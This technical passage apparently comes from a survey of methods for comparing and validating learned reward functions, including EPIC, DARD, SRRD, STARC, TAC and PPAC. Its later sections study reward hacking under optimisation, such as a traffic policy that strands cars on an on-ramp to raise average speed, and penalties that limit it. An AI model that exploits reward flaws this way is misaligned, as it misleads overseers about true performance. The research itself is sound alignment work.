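EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, such as a household robot crossing a room in one step. A learned reward's values on these transitions are close to arbitrary.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this. DARD needs a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Its canonical form is

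$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

where $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. EPIC would draw both from the whole coverage distribution. Potential shaping still cancels. The last term may still pair states that can't follow one another, but both lie within a few steps of $s$, so the learned reward is less likely to be far off. DARD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

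The paper tests both measures in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls an agent crosses a space full of moving obstacles, and in Reacher a robot arm moves its tip to a target. The distances below use transitions from a random policy, and the returns come from policies trained on each reward.

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
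| Shaped copy of the true reward | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| The same, with random values on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Regression, trained on randomly paired states | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the regression model's EPIC distance suggests that it is almost unrelated to the true reward, although its policy does as well as any. Training the same kind of model on the random pairs that EPIC uses reduces the distance to 0.014, which confirms that the distance was high because the original model had not been trained on such pairs. In Reacher, the preference model is closer to the true reward than the regression model under EPIC, even though the preference model's policy earned less than half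 as much. DARD puts the two models in the right order, but their distances of 0.050 and 0.064 are too close to show how much worse the preference model's policy is.

Reacher is the fairer test because, for Bouncing Balls, the researchers deliberately gave the reward models an input that misleads them on impossible transitions. When the researchers repeated the measurements with learned transition models, most distances barely changed, but those under expert coverage in Reacher were about a fifth lower. An inaccurate transition model can therefore make a reward look better than it is.

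DARD is useful only if the environment will stay much the same. EPIC includes impossible transitions, which lets it account for changes such as a door closing. DARD also works poorly when each step is short and the reward is smooth. The transitions it compares then all have nearly the same reward, so small errors in the learned reward dominate the result. The paper shows this in PointMaze, where EPIC had separated good rewards from bad ones.

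### SRRD and missing transitions

Sometimes a team has only a log of transitions with a reward recorded for each, and can't look up the reward for any others. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that such a log may cover only a small share of the conceivable transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 of these, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400.

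EPIC's sampling formula adds up the rewards in the log and divides by the number a complete log would contain, so a missing reward counts as zero and the shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated this with eight states and a reward of 1 for every transition, then added random shaping. The canonical value should be 0 whatever the shaping, and it was 0 when the log contained every transition. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

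Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses averages that a log is likely to contain:

$$\begin{aligned} C_{\text{SRRD}}(R)(s,a,s') = {}& R(s,a,s') - m(s,S_2) + \gamma\, m(s',S_1) - \gamma\, m(S_3,S_4) \\ &- \gamma\, m(S_2,S_6) + \gamma^2 m(S_1,S_5) - \gamma^2 m(S_4,S_5) + \gamma\, m(S_3,S_6) \end{aligned}$$

Here $m(X,Y)$ is the average reward for transitions that start in $X$ and end in $Y$. The sets of states are:

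- $S_1$, the states that follow $s'$, and $S_2$, the non-final states that follow $s$
- $S_3$, every state in the log where a transition starts, and $S_4$, the states those transitions lead to
- $S_5$, the states that follow $S_1$, and $S_6$, the states that follow $S_2$

The first line resembles EPIC and DARD but leaves some shaping, which the other four terms cancel. Six of the eight terms use steps the agent can take. The last two pair states from different parts of the log, but some of those pairs will also appear in the log as steps, because $S_3$ contains $S_2$ and $S_4$ contains $S_1$.

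Nyanhongo and colleagues prove limits on the leftover shaping, assuming the log has nearly all the transitions for the six ordinary terms. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest reward, the relative error is at most $M/Z$ for EPIC, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/3Z$ for SRRD. The comparison is slightly biased toward SRRD because their definition of relative error divides by the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, and that difference alone is enough to halve the limit.

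The experiments are better evidence. They used sampled transitions from 20-by-20 versions of a gridworld and Bouncing Balls to compare a reward with a shaped copy of itself, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with far fewer samples than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the sample covered at most a tenth of the conceivable transitions, and EPIC did barely better than a Pearson distance computed without canonicalizing the rewards.

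They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of recorded behaviour, based on rewards inferred from that behaviour or assigned to it. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. They did not train a policy in either experiment to see whether a smaller SRRD distance means lower regret. With the batches of 32,768 that Gleave and colleagues used, EPIC takes about a billion operations, while DARD and SRRD would take about 35 trillion, so in practice DARD and SRRD need much smaller batches.

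### STARC and differences that no policy can affect

Like potential shaping, redistribution changes a reward without changing the order of policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, suppose an agent presses a left or a right button at every step, and a coin toss then decides whether the next state is heads or tails. Adding a reward of 100 for heads and −100 for tails makes neither button better, because the average addition is zero for both. In a given environment, two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling.

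STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that ignore all of these changes. Each member has three steps:

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards differing only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Normalise: divide the result by its size, as measured by some norm, so that scale drops out.
3. Measure: take the distance between the two normalised rewards.

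For the canonical form, Skalse and colleagues recommend value-adjusted levelling, or VAL:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

Here $T(s,a)$ gives the next states that action $a$ can produce, and the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as random actions. The result is the advantage of action $a$, or how much more return it brings than an average action by $\pi$ in the same state. The formula uses only possible next states. Samples from the environment are enough, so no one needs to write down its rules, but $V^\pi$ has to be estimated separately for each reward.

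In the two-state example used earlier for EPIC, VAL with a random policy gives the same canonical values as EPIC. The Euclidean STARC distance between rewards A and B is 1.05, twice the EPIC distance, because STARC distance runs from 0 to 2 and EPIC distance from 0 to 1.

STARC and EPIC give very different distances in the button example. Suppose the true reward adds 1 for pressing left, the learned reward adds 1 for pressing right, and both include the coin payments. VAL averages out the coin payments. This leaves 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right under the true reward, and the reverse under the learned one, so the STARC distance is 2, the largest possible. EPIC keeps the coin payments, which are identical in the two rewards and much larger than everything else. With all eight transitions weighted equally, the correlation is 0.99995 and the EPIC distance is 0.005.

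### Sound and complete distances

Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if a small value guarantees low regret relative to what was at stake. Formally, there must be a constant $U$ such that, whenever the learned reward $\hat R$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

$$G_R(\pi_1) - G_R(\pi_2) \le U\,\Big(\max_\pi G_R(\pi) - \min_\pi G_R(\pi)\Big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

The left side is the true return lost by moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. The bracket is the range of true returns, from the worst policy to the best. The condition covers every pair of policies, not only the optimal ones.

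EPIC fails this test even though Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound for it. Their bound multiplies the distance by the size of the reward, which can be huge even when the range of returns is tiny. In the button example, the policy trained on the learned reward always presses right and loses 1 per step, which is all there was to gain. The reward's norm is about 100, almost all of it from the coin payments. With a coverage constant of 2, the EPIC bound allows a loss of 16 per step, so it holds but rules nothing out. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment. The environment doesn't have to be random, because large rewards on impossible transitions can inflate the norm in the same way as the coin payments.

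A distance is complete if a large value always means there is a real risk. For some constant $L$ above zero, there must be two policies where the learned reward rates the worse one at least as high as the better one, and their true returns must differ by at least $L$ times the range times the distance. EPIC also fails this test. If the true reward adds 1 for pressing left, and the learned reward does the same but includes the coin payments, both rank all policies identically, yet the EPIC distance is 0.71, the value for unrelated rewards. DARD isn't complete either. Skalse and colleagues construct two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions but still have a positive DARD distance. DARD also has no regret bound.

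In environments with finitely many states and actions, every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC to within constant factors. Soundness guarantees only that some constant exists, so a team can't tell from these results whether a distance of 0.1 is small enough. Each STARC distance is also specific to one environment, so if the reward is going to be used somewhere else, the team has to sample from the new environment instead.

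### STARC in practice

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. For every pair, they computed the regret from optimal policies and checked how well each measure tracked it.

| Canonical form | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC (VAL) | 0.856 |

All three rows use the Euclidean norm. Switching VAL to the sum of absolute values raised its correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm affected EPIC's canonical form much more. Its correlation fell to 0.052 with norms based on the largest value. VAL beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance.

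The environments probably favour STARC because their transitions are random, which leaves plenty of redistribution to remove. In a deterministic environment each action has one outcome, so only impossible transitions can cause problems. Skalse and colleagues also found that a simpler version of VAL, which removes shaping but not redistribution, could do as well when the norm gave impossible transitions no weight.

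The result in a continuous environment is less reassuring. In Reacher, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy is exactly 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the negated reward, which should be 2, was 1.71. Since these are Euclidean distances between normalised rewards, they can be converted into correlations of 0.60 (which should be 1) and −0.46 (which should be −1). Estimation error evidently pulled both towards 0, the value for unrelated rewards. Skalse and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for ranking, because the estimates put the four rewards they compared in the right order.

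A later test casts doubt on that. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, estimated STARC distances in HalfCheetah, the simulated running task. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.67 for a shaped copy of it and 0.25 for a reward with a small bonus for an unrelated goal. A team choosing by STARC would have picked the flawed reward over one equivalent to the true reward. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival measure, but the error is the same kind as in Reacher. A poor estimate of the value function would explain both errors, because shaping cancels only when $V^\pi$ is accurate.

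Estimating $V^\pi$ also takes a lot of computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that it can take about as much as training a policy, which these measures were supposed to avoid. A sensible precaution is to include a shaped copy of the true reward among the candidates. Its distance from the true reward should be zero, so the size of its estimated distance roughly indicates how far the other estimates can be trusted.

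### Ranked behaviour in place of the true reward

All the measures so far need values of the true reward, and often the best a team can get is a person's opinion about which of two runs was better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient for this case. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward under test ranks the same ones by return, and the coefficient is Kendall's correlation between the rankings, in a version that allows for ties:

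$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ counts the pairs on which the rankings agree, and $Q$ counts the pairs on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts the pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ counts the pairs tied only in the person's ranking.

Their example is a self-driving car. The reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked than accept a 10% chance of crashing. The reward matches people's preferences in the other five comparisons among the four options (the three outcomes and the risky policy), so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. No single run would have revealed the disagreement, because it is about how much risk is acceptable.

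The compared trajectories must start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Otherwise, potential shaping could reverse a comparison.

In a small gridworld, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. The 12 trajectories showed quite different behaviour because they came from agents partly trained on different rewards. The researchers then asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. Participants picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranked examples, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The "expert" ranking in this study came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human error.

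In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task: tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time one of the researchers had judged the video clips by eye. Agents trained on the final rewards of the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

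The same paper also proposes Soft-TAC, a training loss that replaces the coefficient's count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns. Reward models trained with Soft-TAC matched or beat those trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on three simulated tasks. A team that trains with this loss needs a separate set of rankings to check the resulting reward model.

### PPAC and its assumption about good examples

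The coefficient depends on having informative comparisons. Wang and colleagues computed it from comparisons between runs by a well-trained agent and runs by a half-trained one. These are easy to tell apart, and every reward that was at all sensible scored a perfect 1. Their own measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), fills in the steps between the two agents:

1. From the preferred runs, estimate how valuable each action is to an expert.
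2. Train a starting policy to imitate the rejected runs.
3. Make the actions that the expert would value more likely, a little at a time, and save policies along the way.
4. Run the saved policies and rank them by their return under the reward being tested.
5. Compute Spearman's correlation between that ranking and the order in which the policies were saved, and average it over starting states.

Each update in step 3 has the form

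$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(\hat A(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage of an action and $\alpha$ controls the size of the step. If the preferred runs are optimal and the estimates exact, each policy is better than the one before. The team builds this sequence once and can use it for every candidate reward.

The results below are for a gridworld where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, and for HalfCheetah.

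| Reward | Door: alignment coefficient | Door: PPAC | HalfCheetah: alignment coefficient | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranks the rewards correctly on both tasks, but it assumes that all the preferred runs come from a single policy that is optimal for the true reward. Wang and colleagues took their preferred runs from agents trained on the true reward until they performed well, so their experiments don't test how PPAC performs when this assumption clearly fails.

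Real preference data usually violates this condition. A preferred run is only better than the other run in its pair, and it may be worse than the rejected run in a different pair. Even deliberate demonstrations are rarely optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that standard models of demonstrators assume some form of noisy optimality, and that data from people visibly differs from data generated under that assumption.

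In a small example of what can go wrong, a driver chooses among a direct route worth 10, a detour worth 8 and a route that ends in a crash, worth 0. The people who supplied the preferred runs always took the detour, out of habit. Suppose the estimate from step 1 rates the detour highest and the direct route second, because the direct route resembles the detour. Suppose also that each update multiplies the odds of the direct route against the crash by 10, and the odds of the detour against the crash by 20. The last column uses a wrong reward that swaps the values of the two safe routes.

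| Policy | Crash | Direct | Detour | True value | Value under the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 6% | 65% | 29% | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 1% | 53% | 47% | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 0% | 36% | 64% | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 0% | 22% | 78% | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The wrong reward rises with each successive policy and gets a PPAC of 1. The true reward peaks at the fourth policy and gets 0.49, about the same as the badly flawed rewards in the experiments. PPAC has in effect measured agreement with the demonstrators' habits. This failure depends on the values estimated in step 1. If the estimate for the direct route had been no higher than the one for crashing, the true reward would also have scored 1.

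A team can test the assumption on tasks where it knows the true reward, by running the saved policies and checking that their true return keeps rising. Wang and colleagues add that a high score is evidence for a reward only on the kind of behaviour in the supplied trajectories, and that scarce data makes the estimates in step 1 unreliable.

### One response per prompt

These measures are much simpler for a language model that answers a prompt and receives one score. Skalse and colleagues explain STARC using a single choice among a fixed set of options. In that setting, two scoring functions rank all gambles over the options the same way exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A set of prompts is a collection of such choices, and each prompt can have its own constant.

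To derive this from VAL, let the prompt $x$ be the state and the response $y$ the action. The episode ends with the response, so there is no later value to add, and $V^\pi(x)$ is just the average score of the policy's responses to $x$. The canonical form is

$$c(R)(x,y) = R(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R(x,y')\big]$$

If a reward model adds an offset $b(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$, the offset appears in both terms and cancels. DARD leads to the same formula because its terms for later steps are all zero. But DARD samples actions independently of the state, which here would mean scoring responses written for other prompts. Sampling responses from the policy for each prompt makes more sense.

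Normalising with the Euclidean norm and halving the distance, so that it runs from 0 to 1 like EPIC's, gives

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_w}{2}}, \qquad \rho_w = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat R, R \mid x)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat R \mid x)\big]\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)\big]}}$$

The covariance and variances are over the policy's responses to one prompt, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts. So $\rho_w$ is a correlation that uses only differences within prompts. In the earlier example, the reward model reversed the order of responses within both the easy and the hard prompt. The ordinary correlation of 0.90 would give a distance of 0.22, while the within-prompt correlation of −1 gives a distance of 1.

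Computing it only requires sampling several responses to each prompt, subtracting the prompt's average learned score from each learned score, doing the same for the true scores, and correlating the results. When people have supplied only preferences, the trajectory alignment coefficient serves the same purpose. It requires compared trajectories to share a starting state, which here means that compared responses must share a prompt. If there are no ties, the coefficient is pairwise accuracy on a different scale.

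The formula gives more weight to prompts with widely spread scores. Suppose two responses to one prompt have true scores of 0 and 10, and the reward model gives them exactly those scores. Two responses to another prompt have true scores of 0 and 1, and the reward model swaps them. The within-prompt correlation is 0.98 and the distance is only 0.10, although the model picks the wrong response on half the prompts. This weighting is reasonable if a point is worth the same on every prompt. But if the second prompt is a medical question that graders marked on a narrower scale, the model has made a serious mistake that barely affects the distance. Averaging the correlations of the individual prompts, which gives 0 here, is safer when the scales aren't comparable.

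### Scale and the KL penalty

EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC all treat a reward and ten times that reward as identical. That is right if training simply maximises the reward, but language-model training usually subtracts a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An offset for the prompt still cancels, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor. The scale doesn't cancel, and multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

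If two responses start out equally likely, their learned scores are one point apart, and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.11. If all scores are multiplied by ten, it gives that response 99.995% of the time, at a divergence of 0.69. The distance between the two versions of the reward is 0, but the second does much more harm if the reward model has the two responses in the wrong order. Any report of the check should therefore include the spread of scores within prompts alongside the distance, and $\beta$ should be set with that spread in mind.

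### Use on language models

Published uses of these distances on language models are hard to find. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC, DARD and STARC as ways to evaluate a reward function for human preferences, but gives no example of a team using one to choose a reward model. Nyanhongo and colleagues mention language models only as future work. Shen and colleagues came closest, using EPIC on text environments, where the true progress at each step was known. Robotics researchers have adopted these distances more readily. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) cites several studies that used EPIC to assess learned rewards, and trains its own reward model to minimise the EPIC distance.

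The one-response formula suggests why. For a chatbot, the distance reduces to a within-prompt correlation, which needs no special name, and with only preference labels it reduces further to pairwise accuracy. The full measures would add something beyond these for agents that take many steps with tools, where potential shaping is possible again and a reward model may score each step. But a team would have to estimate a value function over long stretches of text, and even for a simulated robot arm, existing estimates gave a distance of 0.90 where the true distance was 0.

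## Why agreement on ordinary behaviour can fail under optimisation

Accuracy, correlation and EPIC distance are averages over a sample of behaviour, usually produced by existing policies. Training favours behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores too highly, and so raises the average error along with the average quality. How much of the rise in score reflects better behaviour depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

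### Independent random errors

In the mildest case, the learned reward is the true reward plus noise. Both are normally distributed, and the noise has nothing to do with a response's quality. If $r$ is the correlation between the learned and the true reward, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}, \qquad \text{real share of the gain} = r^2$$

Wen and colleagues derive both quantities, although they compute the accuracy numerically. The second comes from asking how good a response with a given score is on average. If both rewards average zero and the learned reward is $c$, the average true reward is

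$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \hat R = c] = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\,c = r^2 c$$

so a rise of 2 points in the learned reward brings a rise of $2r^2$ in the true one.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation $r$ | Real share of the apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

This share is the true gain divided by the gain in the learned score. The true gain is a larger share, $r$, of what best-of-n would have achieved using the true reward, or 71% at 75% accuracy. The first share is lower because noise spreads out the learned scores, which exaggerates the gain in the learned score.

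In this case, optimising harder never does harm, because the true reward keeps rising in proportion to the score. Real reward models behave worse. Some of Wen and colleagues' results were far from this curve, and experiments often find that the true reward eventually falls, so the errors in real reward models must have more structure than independent noise.

### Rare errors

Suppose one response in 10,000 has a flaw that earns the top score. Best-of-n returns a flawed response whenever the draw contains one, which happens with probability

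$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its highest scores to one response in 10,000. Best-of-100 sampling would then select such a response about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time. The error would barely affect the results of a held-out test. Only one pair in 5,000 contains such a response, so the error can lower pairwise accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, and a test set of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none. The Mirage reward in PointMaze had an error of this kind.

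Reinforcement learning can also exploit a flaw in the reward model, even with a KL penalty. Suppose the reward model gives ordinary responses 0 and flawed ones 1, and the starting policy writes flawed responses 0.01% of the time. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.2, the optimal policy writes them 1.5% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it writes them 69% of the time, so halving the penalty can turn a negligible error into the policy's main behaviour.

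### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking around this gap between ordinary and optimised behaviour. It has two parts:

- A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that some base policy visits. For a language model, the base policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning.
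- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The first part excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, but it still allows enormous errors in places the base policy rarely visits. The second part sets a threshold, so a policy that improves only a little doesn't count as reward hacking.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. In ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. But a policy optimised for speed permanently stops a car on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never slows down for merging cars. Average speed rises, while the cars stuck on the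 ramp wait indefinitely.

A reward model with low error on the base policy's behaviour is also correlated with the true reward on that behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the model's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$. A good held-out score therefore establishes that the reward model is a correlated proxy, but doesn't rule out reward hacking.

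### A lower bound on the true gain

A guarantee also has to take into account how far the policy has moved. Let $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta$ be the changes in average learned and true reward between the base policy and the trained one, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\hat\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(\mu(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a))^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

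Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu$ are the occupancy measures of the two policies, meaning the share of time each one spends on every combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far apart they are. The proof is short:

1. Shift and rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Call the results $z$ (true) and $\hat z$ (learned).
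2. Let $e = \hat z - rz$, the part of the learned reward that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the base policy it has mean 0 and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1 - r^2$.
3. The average of $e$ under the trained policy is therefore $\sum (\mu-\mu_0)\,e$. Write each term as $\sqrt{\mu_0}\,e$ times $(\mu-\mu_0)/\sqrt{\mu_0}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$.
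4. That same average equals $\hat\Delta - r\Delta$. Rearranging gives the bound.

With a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 4, the subtracted term is $\sqrt{0.19 \times 4} = 0.87$. A gain in learned reward below 0.87 standard deviations therefore does not guarantee any improvement in true reward. A learned gain of 1.2 guarantees a true gain of 0.36.

The bound guarantees less true gain at best when the correlation is weaker, even though it divides by $r$. The learned gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is 2 here, so the bound can guarantee a true gain of at most 1.25 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.54 at 0.5.

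For best-of-n, the divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ if no scores are tied. This is a special case of a formula in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The table applies the bound to a single prompt with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9.

| $n$ | Divergence | Learned gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if errors are independent noise |
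|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 32 | 15.3 | 2.07 | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 2.51 | none | 2.26 |

The guaranteed improvement peaks at around 10 responses and disappears between 50 and 60. With more responses, the same correlation can occur with a large improvement or none, depending on where the errors are.

The guarantee also relies on an accurate value of $r$, and rare errors make $r$ hard to measure. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward matches it except that it adds 10 points to one response in 10,000, all of average quality. The correlation is 0.995. A policy that writes only the overrated responses has a divergence of 9,999 and a learned gain of 9.95. The subtracted term is also 9.95, so the bound correctly guarantees no true gain. But a sample of 1,000 responses would probably include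 none of the overrated responses and give a correlation of 1. The subtracted term would then be zero, and the bound would appear to guarantee a true gain of 10.

The bound also gives no information about a policy that does something the base policy never does, because the divergence is then infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, some tasks allow a policy to improve on both rewards even though the bound never rises above zero.

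### What the bound implies for the training penalty

The bound suggests maximising the average learned reward minus a penalty $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda = \sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the base policy. A higher correlation $r$ allows a weaker penalty.

The proposed penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, it uses chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours responses that used to be rare. If a policy writes only responses that the base policy produced one time in 10,000, the KL divergence is 9.2 but the chi-squared divergence is 9,999. Second, it compares the situations the policies reach, while the usual penalty compares only the actions they choose in each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly less insulin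 at every step stays close to the base policy in its actions, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family based only on action probabilities, which includes KL, can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

They compared the penalties in five environments where a reward correlated with the true reward but led to reward hacking. The table gives the median true reward over five training seeds. For the language model, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward.

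| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

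Having some penalty mattered most, since every policy trained without one performed far worse than the base policy. The next most important choice was to compare occupancy measures instead of actions. In the glucose task, occupancy penalties produced most of the available improvement, while action penalties produced none. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In the pandemic task, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on the states visited.

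For a chatbot that answers one prompt, occupancy and action penalties are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. In that setting, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the spread between KL seeds. The clearest advantage of chi-squared was consistency. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the base model 52% to 54% of the time for each of the five chi-squared seeds, but only 12% of the time for one of the KL seeds. The experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 70-million-parameter reward model.

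Laidlaw and colleagues tried many penalty weights and reported the one that gave the best true reward. A team without the true reward can't choose the weight that way. The experiments don't test whether setting the weight from a measured correlation would have worked as well. Occupancy penalties are also harder to implement, because a second network has to learn to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

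Ordinary KL penalties remain useful. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adding one raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.2% to 52.8%, though a penalty on the size of the gradient did better. The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty helped greatly with a standard reward model but made results slightly worse with one fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses.

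A penalty may also make held-out scores more informative. In a separate set of PPO runs by Wen and colleagues, the rank correlation between reward model accuracy and the trained policy's result rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a penalty weight of 0.05. But the most accurate reward model was less likely to produce the best policy when the penalty was used, so the benefit is uncertain.

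### Heavy-tailed errors

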